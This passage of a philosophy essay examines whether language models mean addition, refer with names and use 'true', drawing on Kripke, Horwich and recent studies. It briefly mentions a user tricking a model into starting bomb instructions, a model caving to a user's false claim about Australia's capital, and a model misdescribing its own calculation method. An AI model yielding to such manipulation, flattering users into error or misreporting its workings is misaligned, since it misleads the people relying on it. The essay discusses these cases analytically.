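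Their conclusion is about evidence, while Kripke's was about whether there is any fact for the evidence to reveal. If no finite success can show that a model has acquired a rule, then even a perfect score on their own tests, which are also finite, would not show it. It is more useful to ask which finite results would be stronger evidence than others. Barman and colleagues suggest looking at how a model fails. A model that has acquired the rule should still succeed on longer numbers, or get worse gradually because of limits such as memory. A model that has learned only the patterns in its training examples should fail abruptly outside them.

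The researchers found that small models trained on sums of limited length failed abruptly on longer ones. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, got 94% of sums in that range right, but only 0.1% with 16 or 17 digits and none with 18 or 19. The researchers then gave another small model, Qwen3-0.6B, extra information about which column each digit belonged to. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, it got 34% of sums right with 23 or 24 digits, while the ordinary version got none. The extra information included no instructions for carrying, but it changed how the model handled sums longer than those it had trained on. This shows that a model's design, as well as its past examples, helps determine how it continues, but the design does not make that continuation correct.

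### Tests of ten open models

Barman and colleagues also tested whether models could form a rule and apply it to new cases. They used 214 pairs of word problems with the same structure but different stories and numbers. In one pair, a woman collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the matching problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 89 and 53 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each. A model had to turn the egg problem into a formula, (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*, and then use its own formula to calculate the laboratory's revenue, which is $3,485.

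When the models solved the second problem directly, Qwen3-32B scored 91.6% and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 90.2%. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. The two models therefore looked almost equally good at solving such problems but differed considerably in how well they could state and reuse the method.

When the quantities had up to 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's score for using its formula fell to 43.5%. Much of this drop probably comes from trouble with long calculations, since the model scored only 45.3% when it solved the problems directly with the same values. Of the 191 problems for which it had written a correct formula, it got 181 right with the original numbers and 90 with the large ones.

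In another test, the researchers gave the model a rule for adding, which was to add the last digits of both numbers and any carry, write down the last digit of the result, remove the digits it had used, and repeat. This resembles Warren's account of how Jones can mean addition even for numbers she will never reach, because she is disposed to perform each step correctly. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers.

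The model had to record every step of the rule, but only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record. (An appendix reports no correct executions even under looser scoring, which is hard to reconcile with the 24.) For 55900 + 40560, the model removed the digits in the right order but wrote 0 as the result of every step, then gave the correct answer, 96460. Across all lengths, it removed digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but got the carry right only about as often as it would have by always writing the same digit.

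So the model did not get its answers by carrying out the steps it wrote down, but it may still have been adding. A bookkeeper who adds in her head might fill in an unfamiliar worksheet badly and still enter the right total, and we would not conclude that she means something other than addition by "+". Plus is a function, and a speaker can compute it by many procedures, including ones nobody taught her. Supplying the rule also seems to have helped. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B got 39% of sums right with the rule and 26% when the researchers asked only for the answer.

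These were fairly small models with openly available weights. The researchers gave them no tools and turned off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning before answering. Current systems can write and run a short program, so these scores do not show the most that such systems can do.

### Slips, or a different rule

If Jones added a hundred pairs of 35-digit numbers, she would probably get some of them wrong too, and we would say that she means plus but made mistakes. Linguists would call these errors of performance (what a speaker does on a particular occasion) rather than competence (what she has mastered). A model that gives a wrong sum could likewise be making a mistake in addition, or it could be correctly applying some other rule.

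The rate of failure gives some indication of whether a model's errors are occasional slips. Suppose a model adds correctly except for a small, constant chance of a slip at each digit. If it gets 90% of five-digit sums right, it should get about 0.9⁷, or 48%, of 35-digit sums right, because they are seven times as long. Qwen3-32B's 39% is not far below this. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct got 82% of five-digit sums right, so it should get about 25% right at 35 digits, but it got none. Its failures need some other explanation, as do the sudden collapses of the models that were trained only on shorter numbers.

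Even a sudden collapse may not involve the meaning of "+". Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer sums test whether a model can handle longer numerals as well as add them. A child who hasn't learned to read numbers above a thousand will fail every sum that contains one, even if she knows what addition is.

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on adding pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits each. All the models did worse as the numbers got longer, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. In most of their mistakes, the models either shifted one number out of line with the other or got a borderline carry wrong, for example by carrying from a column that added up to 9. These two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

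The wrong carries look like slips. Bie and colleagues compared them with what would happen if each borderline carry had the same independent probability *p* of going wrong, so that a sum with *n* such carries would come out right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This fitted the results for several of the language models closely, though not perfectly. Smith's failures to carry were different because he made the same mistake every time, so he could be following a rule of his own.

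GPT-5's errors were partly systematic. It did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, apparently because its software divides numerals into groups of three from the left, which otherwise leaves a shorter group at the end. Testing the model on copying and comparing long numbers could show whether this pattern is part of its use of "+" or only interferes with it. If the grouping causes errors in those tasks too, the fault is not specific to addition, and a defender of dispositions could set it aside without assuming that the model means plus.

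Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, looked for the source of wrong carries inside a small model, Qwen3-4B, as it added three ten-digit numbers. They found that the model represents the amount to carry as a continuous quantity. If the columns to the right amount to 1.51, the model should round down and carry 1. They propose that the model's estimate of this quantity is noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Noise of that size will almost never change the carry at 1.51. At 0.98, the estimate will reach 1 about a third of the time, and the model will then carry 1 when it should carry nothing. Errors were in fact most common when the quantity was close to a whole number.

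The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity. By checking the model's digits against the probes' readings, they corrected about 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the correct ones unchanged. In the repaired cases, the model's internal activity contained the information needed for the right digit when the model produced the wrong one, much as if Smith had written "carry 1" in the margin and then forgotten to add it.

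This is good evidence of a slip if the model means plus, but it doesn't show that the model does mean plus. Wen and colleagues used ordinary addition to define the quantity they looked for and to decide which digits were wrong, and Bie and colleagues also used it to identify errors. Someone who thought the model meant another function could disagree about which outputs were errors.

Kripke argued that whether a calculating machine has malfunctioned depends on the program its designer intended it to run, because another designer might have wanted the behavior that the first would call a fault. We can look up the specification of a pocket calculator, whereas nobody wrote a program for addition into a language model. Its developers presumably want it to get sums right, but then the standard comes from what they want and not from the model's dispositions.

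### Whether a mechanism could single out a rule

Jones might have told the sceptic that she counts out two heaps of marbles and combines them. Researchers can sometimes find a model's procedure without asking it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimates the size of the answer, while another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The model combines the two results to get 95.

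When a user asks how it got 95, the model describes the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. People do something similar when they recognise an answer at once and then justify it by the school method. The method may justify the answer perfectly well, but it isn't how they got it. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of the procedure it uses.

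In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found a less orderly mechanism in four older open models. They traced answers to individual neurons, the models' small computing units, many of which responded to a simple numerical pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron raised the probability of every answer between 150 and 180, and others did the same for answers that fitted other patterns. Each had a small effect, but together they made 158 the most probable answer. Switching off the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy more on calculations that fitted the pattern than on others. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a general algorithm nor simply remember the answers.

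Such a model may still mean plus. Jones's school method also relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums, and she may estimate before she calculates. But a bag of heuristics makes the finiteness objection more pressing. A neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 does not help to add 12-digit numbers, so it does not indicate how the model's use of "+" should extend to such sums.

Some networks have tidier mechanisms. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition, in which 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. The network represents numbers as positions on circles and adds their angles. A researcher could test all 144 possible sums on a twelve-hour clock and so detect any rule that differs from addition on even one of them. Kripke's finiteness objection would therefore not apply, but his other two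 would, since a network might get one of the sums wrong and we would need a reason to call that a mistake.

A network contains only numbers, so to identify a mechanism, researchers also have to decide which numbers stand for digits, carries or angles. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can count as carrying out any algorithm if the numbers can be translated in arbitrarily complicated ways. A sceptic could therefore describe a network that adds as one that quadds. Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only simple translations. That is sensible, but it resembles Lewis's reply to Kripke, that of all the meanings that fit a speaker's use, she means the most natural one. Researchers would still have to explain why simplicity helps determine what the model means, and isn't just convenient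 for the people studying it.

Mechanisms may also be too specific to determine meaning. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch to add, giving each answer as a single token, can use several strategies. Their representations depend partly on the optimizer, the method for adjusting the weights during training. If the mechanism determined the meaning, two models could agree on every sum but mean different things by "+" because their developers had chosen different optimizers. We wouldn't say that two accountants mean different things by "+" just because they learned to add by different methods.

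### Whether training makes an answer correct

Developers reward some outputs and not others, but this does not seem enough to supply the missing standard and make "125" the correct answer for the model. The first round of training makes whatever came next in the text more probable, whether or not it is true. If a web page contains "19 + 19 = 28", training on that page makes "28" more probable, but no more correct. Later training can reward true sums, but whoever designed the rewards has already used addition to decide which sums are true. They have also rewarded only finitely many answers, so the sceptic can ask whether they were rewarding plus or quus.

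In *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, Janović and Babič (2026) give training a larger role. They start from Horwich's theory that a word's meaning is the basic regularity that explains its use, and ask whether chatbots can follow rules in that sense. A speaker may follow a rule explicitly, by knowing and applying it, or implicitly, without being able to state it. Something can also merely behave as if it followed a rule, as the Earth does when it orbits the Sun. Janović and Babič think there is some reason to say that chatbots follow rules implicitly, because training may have built into them the regularities in how the community uses words.

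But bees also dance in regular patterns. To separate speakers from bees, Horwich considered requiring that a rule-follower be able to correct herself, though he doubted that this was necessary. Janović and Babič think that language models do badly on this test because they revise an answer only when a user prompts them to. That is too strong, since models sometimes change course unprompted. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user tricked Claude into starting to give instructions for making a bomb, and Claude finished the sentence and then refused to continue, without another message from the user. But the ability to revise an answer does not supply a standard of correctness. Smith might write "38" for 19 + 19, look again, and "correct" it to "28". A change counts as self-correction only if it improves the answer, and whether it does depends on what the speaker means.

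Janović and Babič also discuss the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who thought that children acquire the rules of language through training. Adults encourage some responses and discourage others until the child's speech fits a pattern, and only later can she treat the pattern as a rule that she and others ought to follow. If people come to be bound by rules in this way, being trained doesn't prevent a model from being bound by them too. In Janović and Babič's view, however, a child learns to object when someone breaks the rule, whereas a model only becomes less likely to break it. But models can also find mistakes in other people's sums, so the difference is not as sharp as they suggest. Janović and Babič cautiously conclude that chatbots' behaviour neither confirms Horwich's theory nor refutes its rivals.

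*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes the stricter view that a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition. On this view, following a rule requires taking part in a practice where other people can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Barman and colleagues similarly contrast a human speaker, who is held to the rule by an ongoing practice, with a model taking a test, whose answers are checked only against a fixed record of past judgements.

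That contrast fits a model taking a test better than one talking to users, who correct it every day. But these corrections usually leave the weights unchanged, so the next user talks to a model with the same dispositions. Corrections can also be wrong. The user who insisted that Sydney is the capital of Australia was correcting the model, and the model changed its answer to agree. If other people's corrections were enough to set the standard, the model's second answer would have been right. It was wrong because of where Australia's capital is and what "capital" means in English, neither of which depends on what this user or the model's training rewarded.

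## Whether a model's words get their meaning from human use

English speakers as a community settle what "capital" means, so a user who insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia cannot change it. Perhaps the community's use also gives a model's words their meaning. If so, it doesn't matter if the model's own dispositions fit more than one rule. The idea owes a good deal to Kripke himself, who defended a similar account of names in *Naming and Necessity*, his 1970 lectures, published as a book in 1980.

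### How a name passes from speaker to speaker

Kripke argued against an older view, associated with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, that a name refers to whoever fits the description a speaker connects with it. Many people know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist. That description also fits Murray Gell-Mann, but when these people say "Feynman" they refer to Feynman. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb is still talking about Einstein, and is wrong about him, even if the description fits someone else.

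In Kripke's alternative, Feynman's parents name their baby and talk about him to their friends, and the name spreads "from link to link as if by a chain". A speaker at the far end of the chain refers to Feynman because her use of the name goes back through other speakers to him, even if she has forgotten where she heard it.

Steffen Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) divides the account into two parts. First, somebody fixes what the name refers to, by pointing or by description, as when Londoners used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed certain murders. Second, other speakers join the chain. Each has to hear the name from someone who already uses it and intend to use it for the same thing. A speaker who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark starts a new chain.

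Kripke called this a picture, not a full theory. One of his own examples shows that a chain is not always enough. The name "Santa Claus" goes back to a historical saint, but people who use it today are not talking about him.

### Whether a model can join the chain

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants at a picnic whose tracks happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence as a text message. He has read only one sentence about Giuseppe Peano and knows nothing else about him. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved it, while the ants have said nothing about anyone. Luke's message is about Peano because of the history of the name he picked up. His belief can't explain this, because what he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead.

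A model trained on the sentence that Luke read could make the same mistake. But many people doubt that its words would refer to anyone, since it has only received strings of symbols. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a model to an octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. The octopus might imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly without ever having come across a coconut. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of respondents to a 2022 survey of the field agreed with the wider claim that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

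Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a string's history can determine what it refers to even if the model has no access to that history. Luke has no access to the history of "Peano" either. They think reference depends on whether the model, like Luke, belongs to a community that uses the name for Peano, and they leave open whether it does. If membership requires an intention to use words as others do, they think the intention must be undemanding, because small children refer to people without a clear idea of a linguistic community.

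They also describe Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to converse, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano. But Izzy has a mind, and one of his messages, "Get me out of here!", suggests that he has intentions. His case is good evidence that an isolated speaker can refer, but it doesn't show that a speaker without intentions can.

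Koch tries to explain how a model's names could refer without the intention that Kripke described. He assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, and he separates picking up a name from using it later. People usually use names automatically, so later uses require only that the speaker does not intend to depart from the earlier reference. But when a speaker first picks up a name, something has to ensure that later uses will continue the existing one. Kripke's intention does this in people, and Koch argues that design does it in models, because developers build them to apply words as the training text does. Kripke needed the intention only to rule out cases like the aardvark, so a system that cannot decide to depart from the existing use doesn't need it.

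Koch extends the argument to words such as "water", "gold" and "money", which people can introduce using samples. His conclusion is about the words in a model's output, and he leaves open whether the model itself refers to anything. What a person refers to can also differ from what their words refer to. A woman who admires a wolfhound and calls it "that deerhound" has the wolfhound in mind, but her words are about a deerhound.

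### Grammar, design or causal history

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (Green, 2025), Mitchell Green accepts Koch's conclusion but not his argument for it. He doubts that models apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from, since they work with statistics about words and cannot look at a beach ball and call it red. He relies instead on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is uttering words as the grammar of a language requires. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. The sentence would still mean that the dog barks, and he might say something true without knowing what he was saying. By contrast, dust that settled on a worktop in the shape of that sentence would contain no words. Models are sensitive to grammar, so in Green's view they produce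 real words with their usual meanings.

Koch replied in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025) that his claim was about what developers design models to do, not how the models do it. He also thinks that Green makes phatic acts too easy to perform. A cough that sounds exactly like "go" is not the word "go", because the person coughing did not intend to speak English. So if models have no intentions, they cannot perform phatic acts. Grammar also cannot connect a name with its bearer. If Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and somebody he has never heard of happens to be called that, he hasn't referred to that person, even if his grammar is perfect.

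The last objection seems right. Green could say that Koch's invention and the person's name are different words that look alike. But the obvious reason to call them different is that they have different histories, so Green would need Koch's causal chain too. The cough is a weaker example. It resembles a word by accident, whereas a model writes "go" because its training text contained "go". A causal history might therefore replace the intention in Green's account, as it does in Koch's.

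*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that training continues any chain of reference. It compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy, where the result doesn't depend on what Kant meant. On this account, a model's outputs can be true or false because its designers intended it to give true answers. Similarly, a thermostat that correctly shows 70.3°F displays a truth, and a bank's automatic message to "Samuel" can refer to a particular customer even though nobody at the bank has him in mind.

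The designers' intentions may help to explain why an output counts as an answer at all, but they can't determine whom most of the names refer to, because the designers have never heard of most of these people. At best, the designers intend each name to refer to whoever it refers to in human writing, in which case the names still inherit their reference from human use. The essay's case against Koch also relies partly on ChatGPT's account of its own workings. The author defends this by saying that ChatGPT is repeating public documentation. But documentation can only describe how training works, and Koch could accept all of it and still hold that training preserves reference.

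Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, consider systems that don't produce sentences. In their example, a bank's program called SmartCredit gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a score of 550, and she asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The calculations alone don't explain it, because the same program could have ended up estimating political affiliation if it had been trained on different data. Cappelen and Dever start by explaining it through the program's history, in which programmers trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored.

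Cappelen and Dever are externalists, who think that facts outside a speaker's head determine what she refers to. They think existing externalist theories rely on features that human speakers merely happen to have, such as intentions, and that a theory for AI should leave these out. They propose that when an AI system uses a name, it can refer to the dominant causal source of the information it received in training.

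In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye object that few effects represent their causes. Smoke from a chimney, for example, isn't about the fire. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly objects that externalism doesn't fully explain reference if reference is more than a causal chain. A defender of inheritance can reply that training text differs from smoke because it consists of words that people were already using to refer. This reply doesn't explain how those people came to refer to anything, but that is a question about human language.

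### Rare, borrowed and invented names

"Canberra" is an easy case for all these accounts because it occurs very often in human writing and nearly always refers to the same city, but other names are harder.

Suppose a model's training text included a local newspaper article that mentioned a village doctor called Ilse Tarnowska. One sentence was enough for Luke, and it may be enough for the model if it left a trace that later leads the model to write her name. But the model could also produce "Ilse Tarnowska" by combining a common first name with a surname it had seen elsewhere. The outputs would look identical, but on Koch's account only the first would be about the doctor. Researchers might have to retrain the model without the article to find out which had happened.

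If a famous skier is also called Ilse Tarnowska, she will be the dominant source of what the model has learned in connection with the name, and Cappelen and Dever's principle seems to make every use of the name refer to her. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise this problem for "Muhammad". Millions of people have that name, so there may be no dominant source, or the source may be a famous boxer. In the second case, the name refers to the boxer even when the model's output is meant to give some other Muhammad his credit score.

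They add that a model encodes "Muhammad" as the same list of numbers whoever it refers to, but this is true only at the first step. The network then adjusts those numbers according to the surrounding text, so the name has one representation next to "heavyweight" and another next to "credit score". Green similarly expects the context to show whether a model's "Aristotle" refers to the philosopher or the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. Where it doesn't, he accepts that there may be no fact about which one the model means, and notes that people are sometimes ambiguous without realising it.

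Koch can more easily explain a name that the user introduces. Suppose a user writes that her aardvark is called Napoleon and asks what Napoleon should eat, and the model recommends termites. The model picked up this use of the name from someone who was already using it, though not from its training text. Koch allows that a model can inherit reference from a chat message. The new reference normally lasts only for that chat, because most models do not learn from what users write. Cappelen and Dever's principle would have to count information from the conversation as well as from training, or it would imply that "Napoleon" in the model's answer refers to the emperor.

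A name that a model invents may refer to nobody, as when the model cites a study by a Professor Ottoline Brask who doesn't exist. The other words in the citation keep their meanings, so a reader knows what kind of study to look for and can discover that there is no such study. If there is a real Ottoline Brask who has no connection with the model's training, then on Koch's account the sentence is not about her, although readers may think it is.

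A model might also invent a name for something real. While repairing a program, for example, it might call one fault "the Tuesday bug" and explain that the name refers to whatever makes the server crash on Tuesdays. Koch thinks it plausible that a model could introduce a name like this and that users could then adopt it. But in his account, being designed to continue existing use takes the place of intention, and a new name has no existing use. Perhaps the description fixes the reference without anyone intending it to, or perhaps the name refers to nothing until the user takes it up. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have raised such cases as a problem for the view that models only pass on meanings that people gave to words.

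### "Not", "every" and "true"

Green observes that Koch's argument covers names and words for kinds of thing but leaves out words like "every" and "not". Nobody could have introduced "not" by pointing at something. The omission matters because the model's first and second answers about Canberra differ mainly by a "not", and the first contains the word "true".

Alternatively, such words may get their meaning from their connections with other words. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes a view of this kind to Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who think that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and that a model can learn those relations from text. For example, we may infer "A and B" from the two statements A and B, and we may infer either statement from "A and B". On this theory, a model that reliably makes these inferences means "and" by the word "and".

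Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic component can follow the same pattern, switching on only when both its inputs are on, without meaning anything. The pattern amounts to "and" only if it connects statements, so this reply depends on their earlier argument that a model's outputs do not state anything. But if the other words in the model's sentences get their meanings from human use, the pattern does connect things that can be true or false.

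A more serious problem is that the theory again makes the meaning of "every" depend on the model's own use. Even if a model reasons perfectly with "every" about any group small enough for it to handle, its dispositions also fit a quus-like word that ignores some members of larger groups. Inheritance was attractive because it seemed to avoid this problem.

A model's words might still get their meaning from human use if speakers can defer to their community. In Putnam's example, a man who cannot tell elms from beeches still means elm by "elm" because he defers to people who know about trees. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe and reject a version called weak deference, which requires no intention and applies to every word. On this version, a word has its conventional meaning if the speaker acquired it by interacting with a community that has used it with that meaning.

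Deference works less well for "not" than for "elm". Logicians disagree about negation, but ordinary speakers don't defer to them about what "not" means. A person also needs some grasp of "not" before he can defer about anything else. A botanist can correct the speaker in Putnam's example because he knows that "this is an elm" and "this is not an elm" cannot both be right about the same tree. Someone who put "not" into sentences at random could not make it mean *not* by deciding to mean whatever everyone else does.

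It seems reasonable to require that a speaker got the word from the community and uses it well enough for her departures from common use to count as mistakes. The teacher in Kripke's example applied a similar test before saying that Jones meant plus. The speaker's use can then be patchy, because it only has to qualify her for a meaning that the community supplies. Current models appear to pass this test for "not" and "every" in ordinary sentences. If so, when a model calls "the patients didn't improve" false although two of the five did not, it is still using the English word "not", perhaps wrongly, rather than a private word of its own. "True" could get its meaning in the same way, provided that English speakers' use gives it a definite meaning.

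None of this answers Kripke's sceptic, since a community's dispositions are as finite as a model's. If nothing makes it true that English speakers mean plus by "+", a model has no such meaning to inherit from them. But then Jones wouldn't mean plus by "+" either, so the problem wouldn't be specific to models.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose texts have the same grammar and statistics as ours but mean something quite different. A model trained on those texts would plausibly end up with the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on ours. They use this case against Lederman and Mahowald, who hold that models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible. The case does not count against inheritance, because Hilary Putnam made much the same point about people. He described a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different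 chemical composition. Before anyone there knew chemistry, its inhabitants thought and spoke about "water" exactly as people did here, but they were referring to a different liquid. If people's words can differ in reference without any difference in their heads, a model's words can do so without any difference in its weights.

### Meaning without commitment

If a model's words inherit their meaning from human use, a model that writes "Canberra is not the capital" has written a false sentence, whatever answer it was disposed to give and whatever, if anything, it had in mind. Nobody can excuse the answer by suggesting that the model means something else by "capital". Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that a proper theory of human language already applies to chatbots, because what people say can also differ from what they have in mind.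 A tired teacher who is thinking of Canberra but writes "Sydney" on the board as Australia's capital has still written something false. They add that calling a chatbot's text meaningful doesn't mean endorsing it.

A chatbot's sentence can have a meaning without the chatbot endorsing it. Green separates phatic acts from acts such as claiming and reporting, in which a speaker commits herself to what she says, and he takes no position on whether models can perform the latter. A phrasebook for visitors to Australia might contain the sentence "The last train leaves at nine." The sentence's meaning is clear, and it may well be false tonight, but a traveller who misses her train has no complaint against the publisher, who wasn't reporting the train's departure time. A model's answer about Canberra could likewise get all its meaning from English speakers without the model being committed to its truth.

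## How use could fix the meaning of "true", and how models use the word

A model's word "true" can get its meaning from English speakers only if their use gives it one. People seldom define "true", and they have no experts on it to defer to. But they almost all agree that, for example, someone who accepts that Canberra is the capital of Australia should also accept that it is true that Canberra is the capital, and vice versa. Some philosophers think this agreement is all there is to the word's meaning.

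### The equivalence schema

The agreement has a general form, called the equivalence schema:

"*p*" is true if and only if *p*

Any sentence can replace *p*, as in "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". The left-hand side is about a sentence, and the right-hand side is about snow.

In *Truth*, Horwich (1998) argues that this triviality captures truth entirely. He states it for propositions (what sentences express) rather than for sentences, which makes little difference here. In his general theory's terms, the basic regularity in our use of "true" is that we are ready to accept instances of the schema without deriving them from anything else. We don't first have to know what truth consists in, such as a correspondence between sentences and facts. Horwich credits the rough idea to earlier philosophers, including Frege, Ramsey and Quine.

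Even if "It is true that snow is white" adds nothing to "Snow is white", the word "true" is useful for generalising. A man who has forgotten what his accountant told him can still say, "Everything she told me is true." Without the word, he would have to say that if she told him the form was due in April then it was due in April, that if she told him he owed nothing then he owed nothing, and so on for everything she might have said.

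An observer can check whether a model accepts instances of the schema. A model that answered "yes" to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and "no" to "Is it true that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" would be misusing "true". But a model can follow the schema and still say something false. For example, after the user's third complaint, it could write that Canberra is not the capital and add that this is true.

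The schema also has contradictory instances. If L is the sentence "L is not true", the schema implies that L is true if and only if L is not true. This is the liar paradox. Horwich responds by excluding the instances that lead to paradox, but he then needs to say which ones they are, and the sentence alone isn't always enough to tell. In an example from Kripke, Jones makes the seemingly ordinary remark that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Suppose that Jones says nothing else about Watergate, and that Nixon's assertions about it are half true and half false, apart from one more, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true". Then Jones's remark is true if and only if it is false.

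### A learner's rule

In *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, Kripke (1975) described how someone could learn the word "true" without first learning which sentences could be paradoxical. The learner already speaks a language that lacks the word. Her teacher's only rule is that she may call a sentence true exactly when she is entitled to assert it, and may deny that it is true exactly when she is entitled to deny the sentence itself.

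A speaker who can assert that snow is white may call "Snow is white" true. That entitles her to assert a new sentence, "'Snow is white' is true", so she may call that sentence true as well.

Kripke turned this idea into a mathematical construction that proceeds in rounds. At the start, every sentence is undecided. In each round, we evaluate all the sentences at once, using the previous round's results whenever a sentence mentions truth. One version uses the logician Stephen Kleene's rules for sentences with undecided parts. "A or B" is true if either part is true, and "A and B" is false if either part is false, even if the other part is undecided. The negation of an undecided sentence is undecided.

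The rounds work out as follows for five sentences:

| Sentence | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Canberra is the capital of Australia. | true | true | true | true |
| 2: Sentence 1 is true. | undecided | true | true | true |
| 3: Sentence 2 is true or the liar is true. | undecided | undecided | true | true |
| Liar: The liar is not true. | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
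| Truth-teller: The truth-teller is true. | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |

Sentence 1 does not mention truth, so geographical facts determine its truth value in the first round. Sentence 2 gets its value one round after sentence 1, and sentence 3 gets its value one round after sentence 2. The liar and the truth-teller never get a value in this process, because the value of each depends on itself.

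A later round never reverses a verdict, so the process eventually reaches a fixed point, where another round would change nothing. Reaching it may take infinitely many rounds if the language can generalise about infinitely many sentences. At a fixed point, a sentence always has the same status as the sentence that calls it true, which is what the learner's rule was meant to achieve. Kripke called sentences such as the first three "grounded", because we can trace their truth values back to sentences that do not mention truth.

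The liar and the truth-teller are both ungrounded, but they behave differently if we try to give them a truth value. If we stipulate at the start that the truth-teller is true, every later round evaluates it as true, and we reach a different fixed point. Stipulating that it is false works equally well, and the learner's rule doesn't determine which she should choose. If we stipulate that the liar is true, the next round makes it false, and the one after that makes it true again. It has no truth value at any fixed point, and Kripke called such sentences paradoxical. *Modal Definability in Kripke's Theory of Truth* (Walsh, 2024) also describes a "tautology-teller", which says of itself that it is either true or not true. It is undecided at the smallest fixed point and true at some larger ones, but never false.

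Kripke's formal construction does not depend on what the learner knows. A sentence about what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday comes out true or false in the first round, although nobody is entitled to assert or deny it. So "undecided" in the construction never means "unknown". A real learner who follows the rule using her own evidence will decline to judge both the sentence about Caesar and the liar sentence, but for different reasons.

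### A rival that the schema may not exclude

Kripke's sceptic could ask what makes "true" mean true rather than something else that fits everything English speakers have said, such as "trew". A sentence is trew if and only if it is true and has fewer than a trillion words. Reading a trillion words at 250 words a minute would take more than seven thousand years, so every sentence that anybody has read is either both true and trew or neither.

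The instances of the schema that speakers are disposed to accept do not exclude this rival, because they all hold for "trew" as well. If *s* is a true sentence longer than the limit, "'*s*' is trew if and only if *s*" is wrong, because *s* is true but not trew. A speaker who accepted every instance of the schema for "true" therefore could not mean trew by it. But nobody is disposed to accept the instance for such a sentence, because it contains *s* twice and is more than two trillion words long.

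Horwich could answer that speakers accept the general pattern, not just the instances short enough to consider. But the sceptic will ask whether this pattern covers every sentence or only sentences below the limit. A rule offered to explain how someone uses a word can be reinterpreted, as Jones's rule for counting marbles was.

A more promising way to exclude the rival is to use short sentences that generalise about long ones. Most speakers would agree that joining two true sentences with "and" always gives a true sentence. This principle fails for "trew". If two trew sentences have 600 billion words each, joining them gives a sentence over the limit, so it isn't trew. A speaker or a model can accept the principle without reading either sentence. The sceptic then has to reinterpret "always" so that it ignores very long sentences.

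This helps somewhat, because the sceptic can no longer reinterpret "true" and leave the rest of the language alone. Each further word he reinterprets gives a defender of Lewis more reason to say that the standard interpretation is the natural one. But the schema alone does not provide this help. The philosopher Anil Gupta objected to Horwich that accepting the schema's instances one by one does not explain why we accept generalisations about truth. Someone could accept that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and the same for every other sentence she considers, without concluding anything about all sentences.

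For shorter sentences, the schema shifts the problem from the meaning of "true" to the meaning of the other words. Under the schema, "68 + 57 = 125" is true if and only if 68 + 57 is 125, but that doesn't settle what a speaker means by "+". If she means quus, she should deny both that 68 + 57 is 125 and that the sentence is true, and she will be using "true" correctly. The schema specifies how "true" relates to the other sentences of a language, so any doubt about what those sentences mean is also a doubt about which of them are true.

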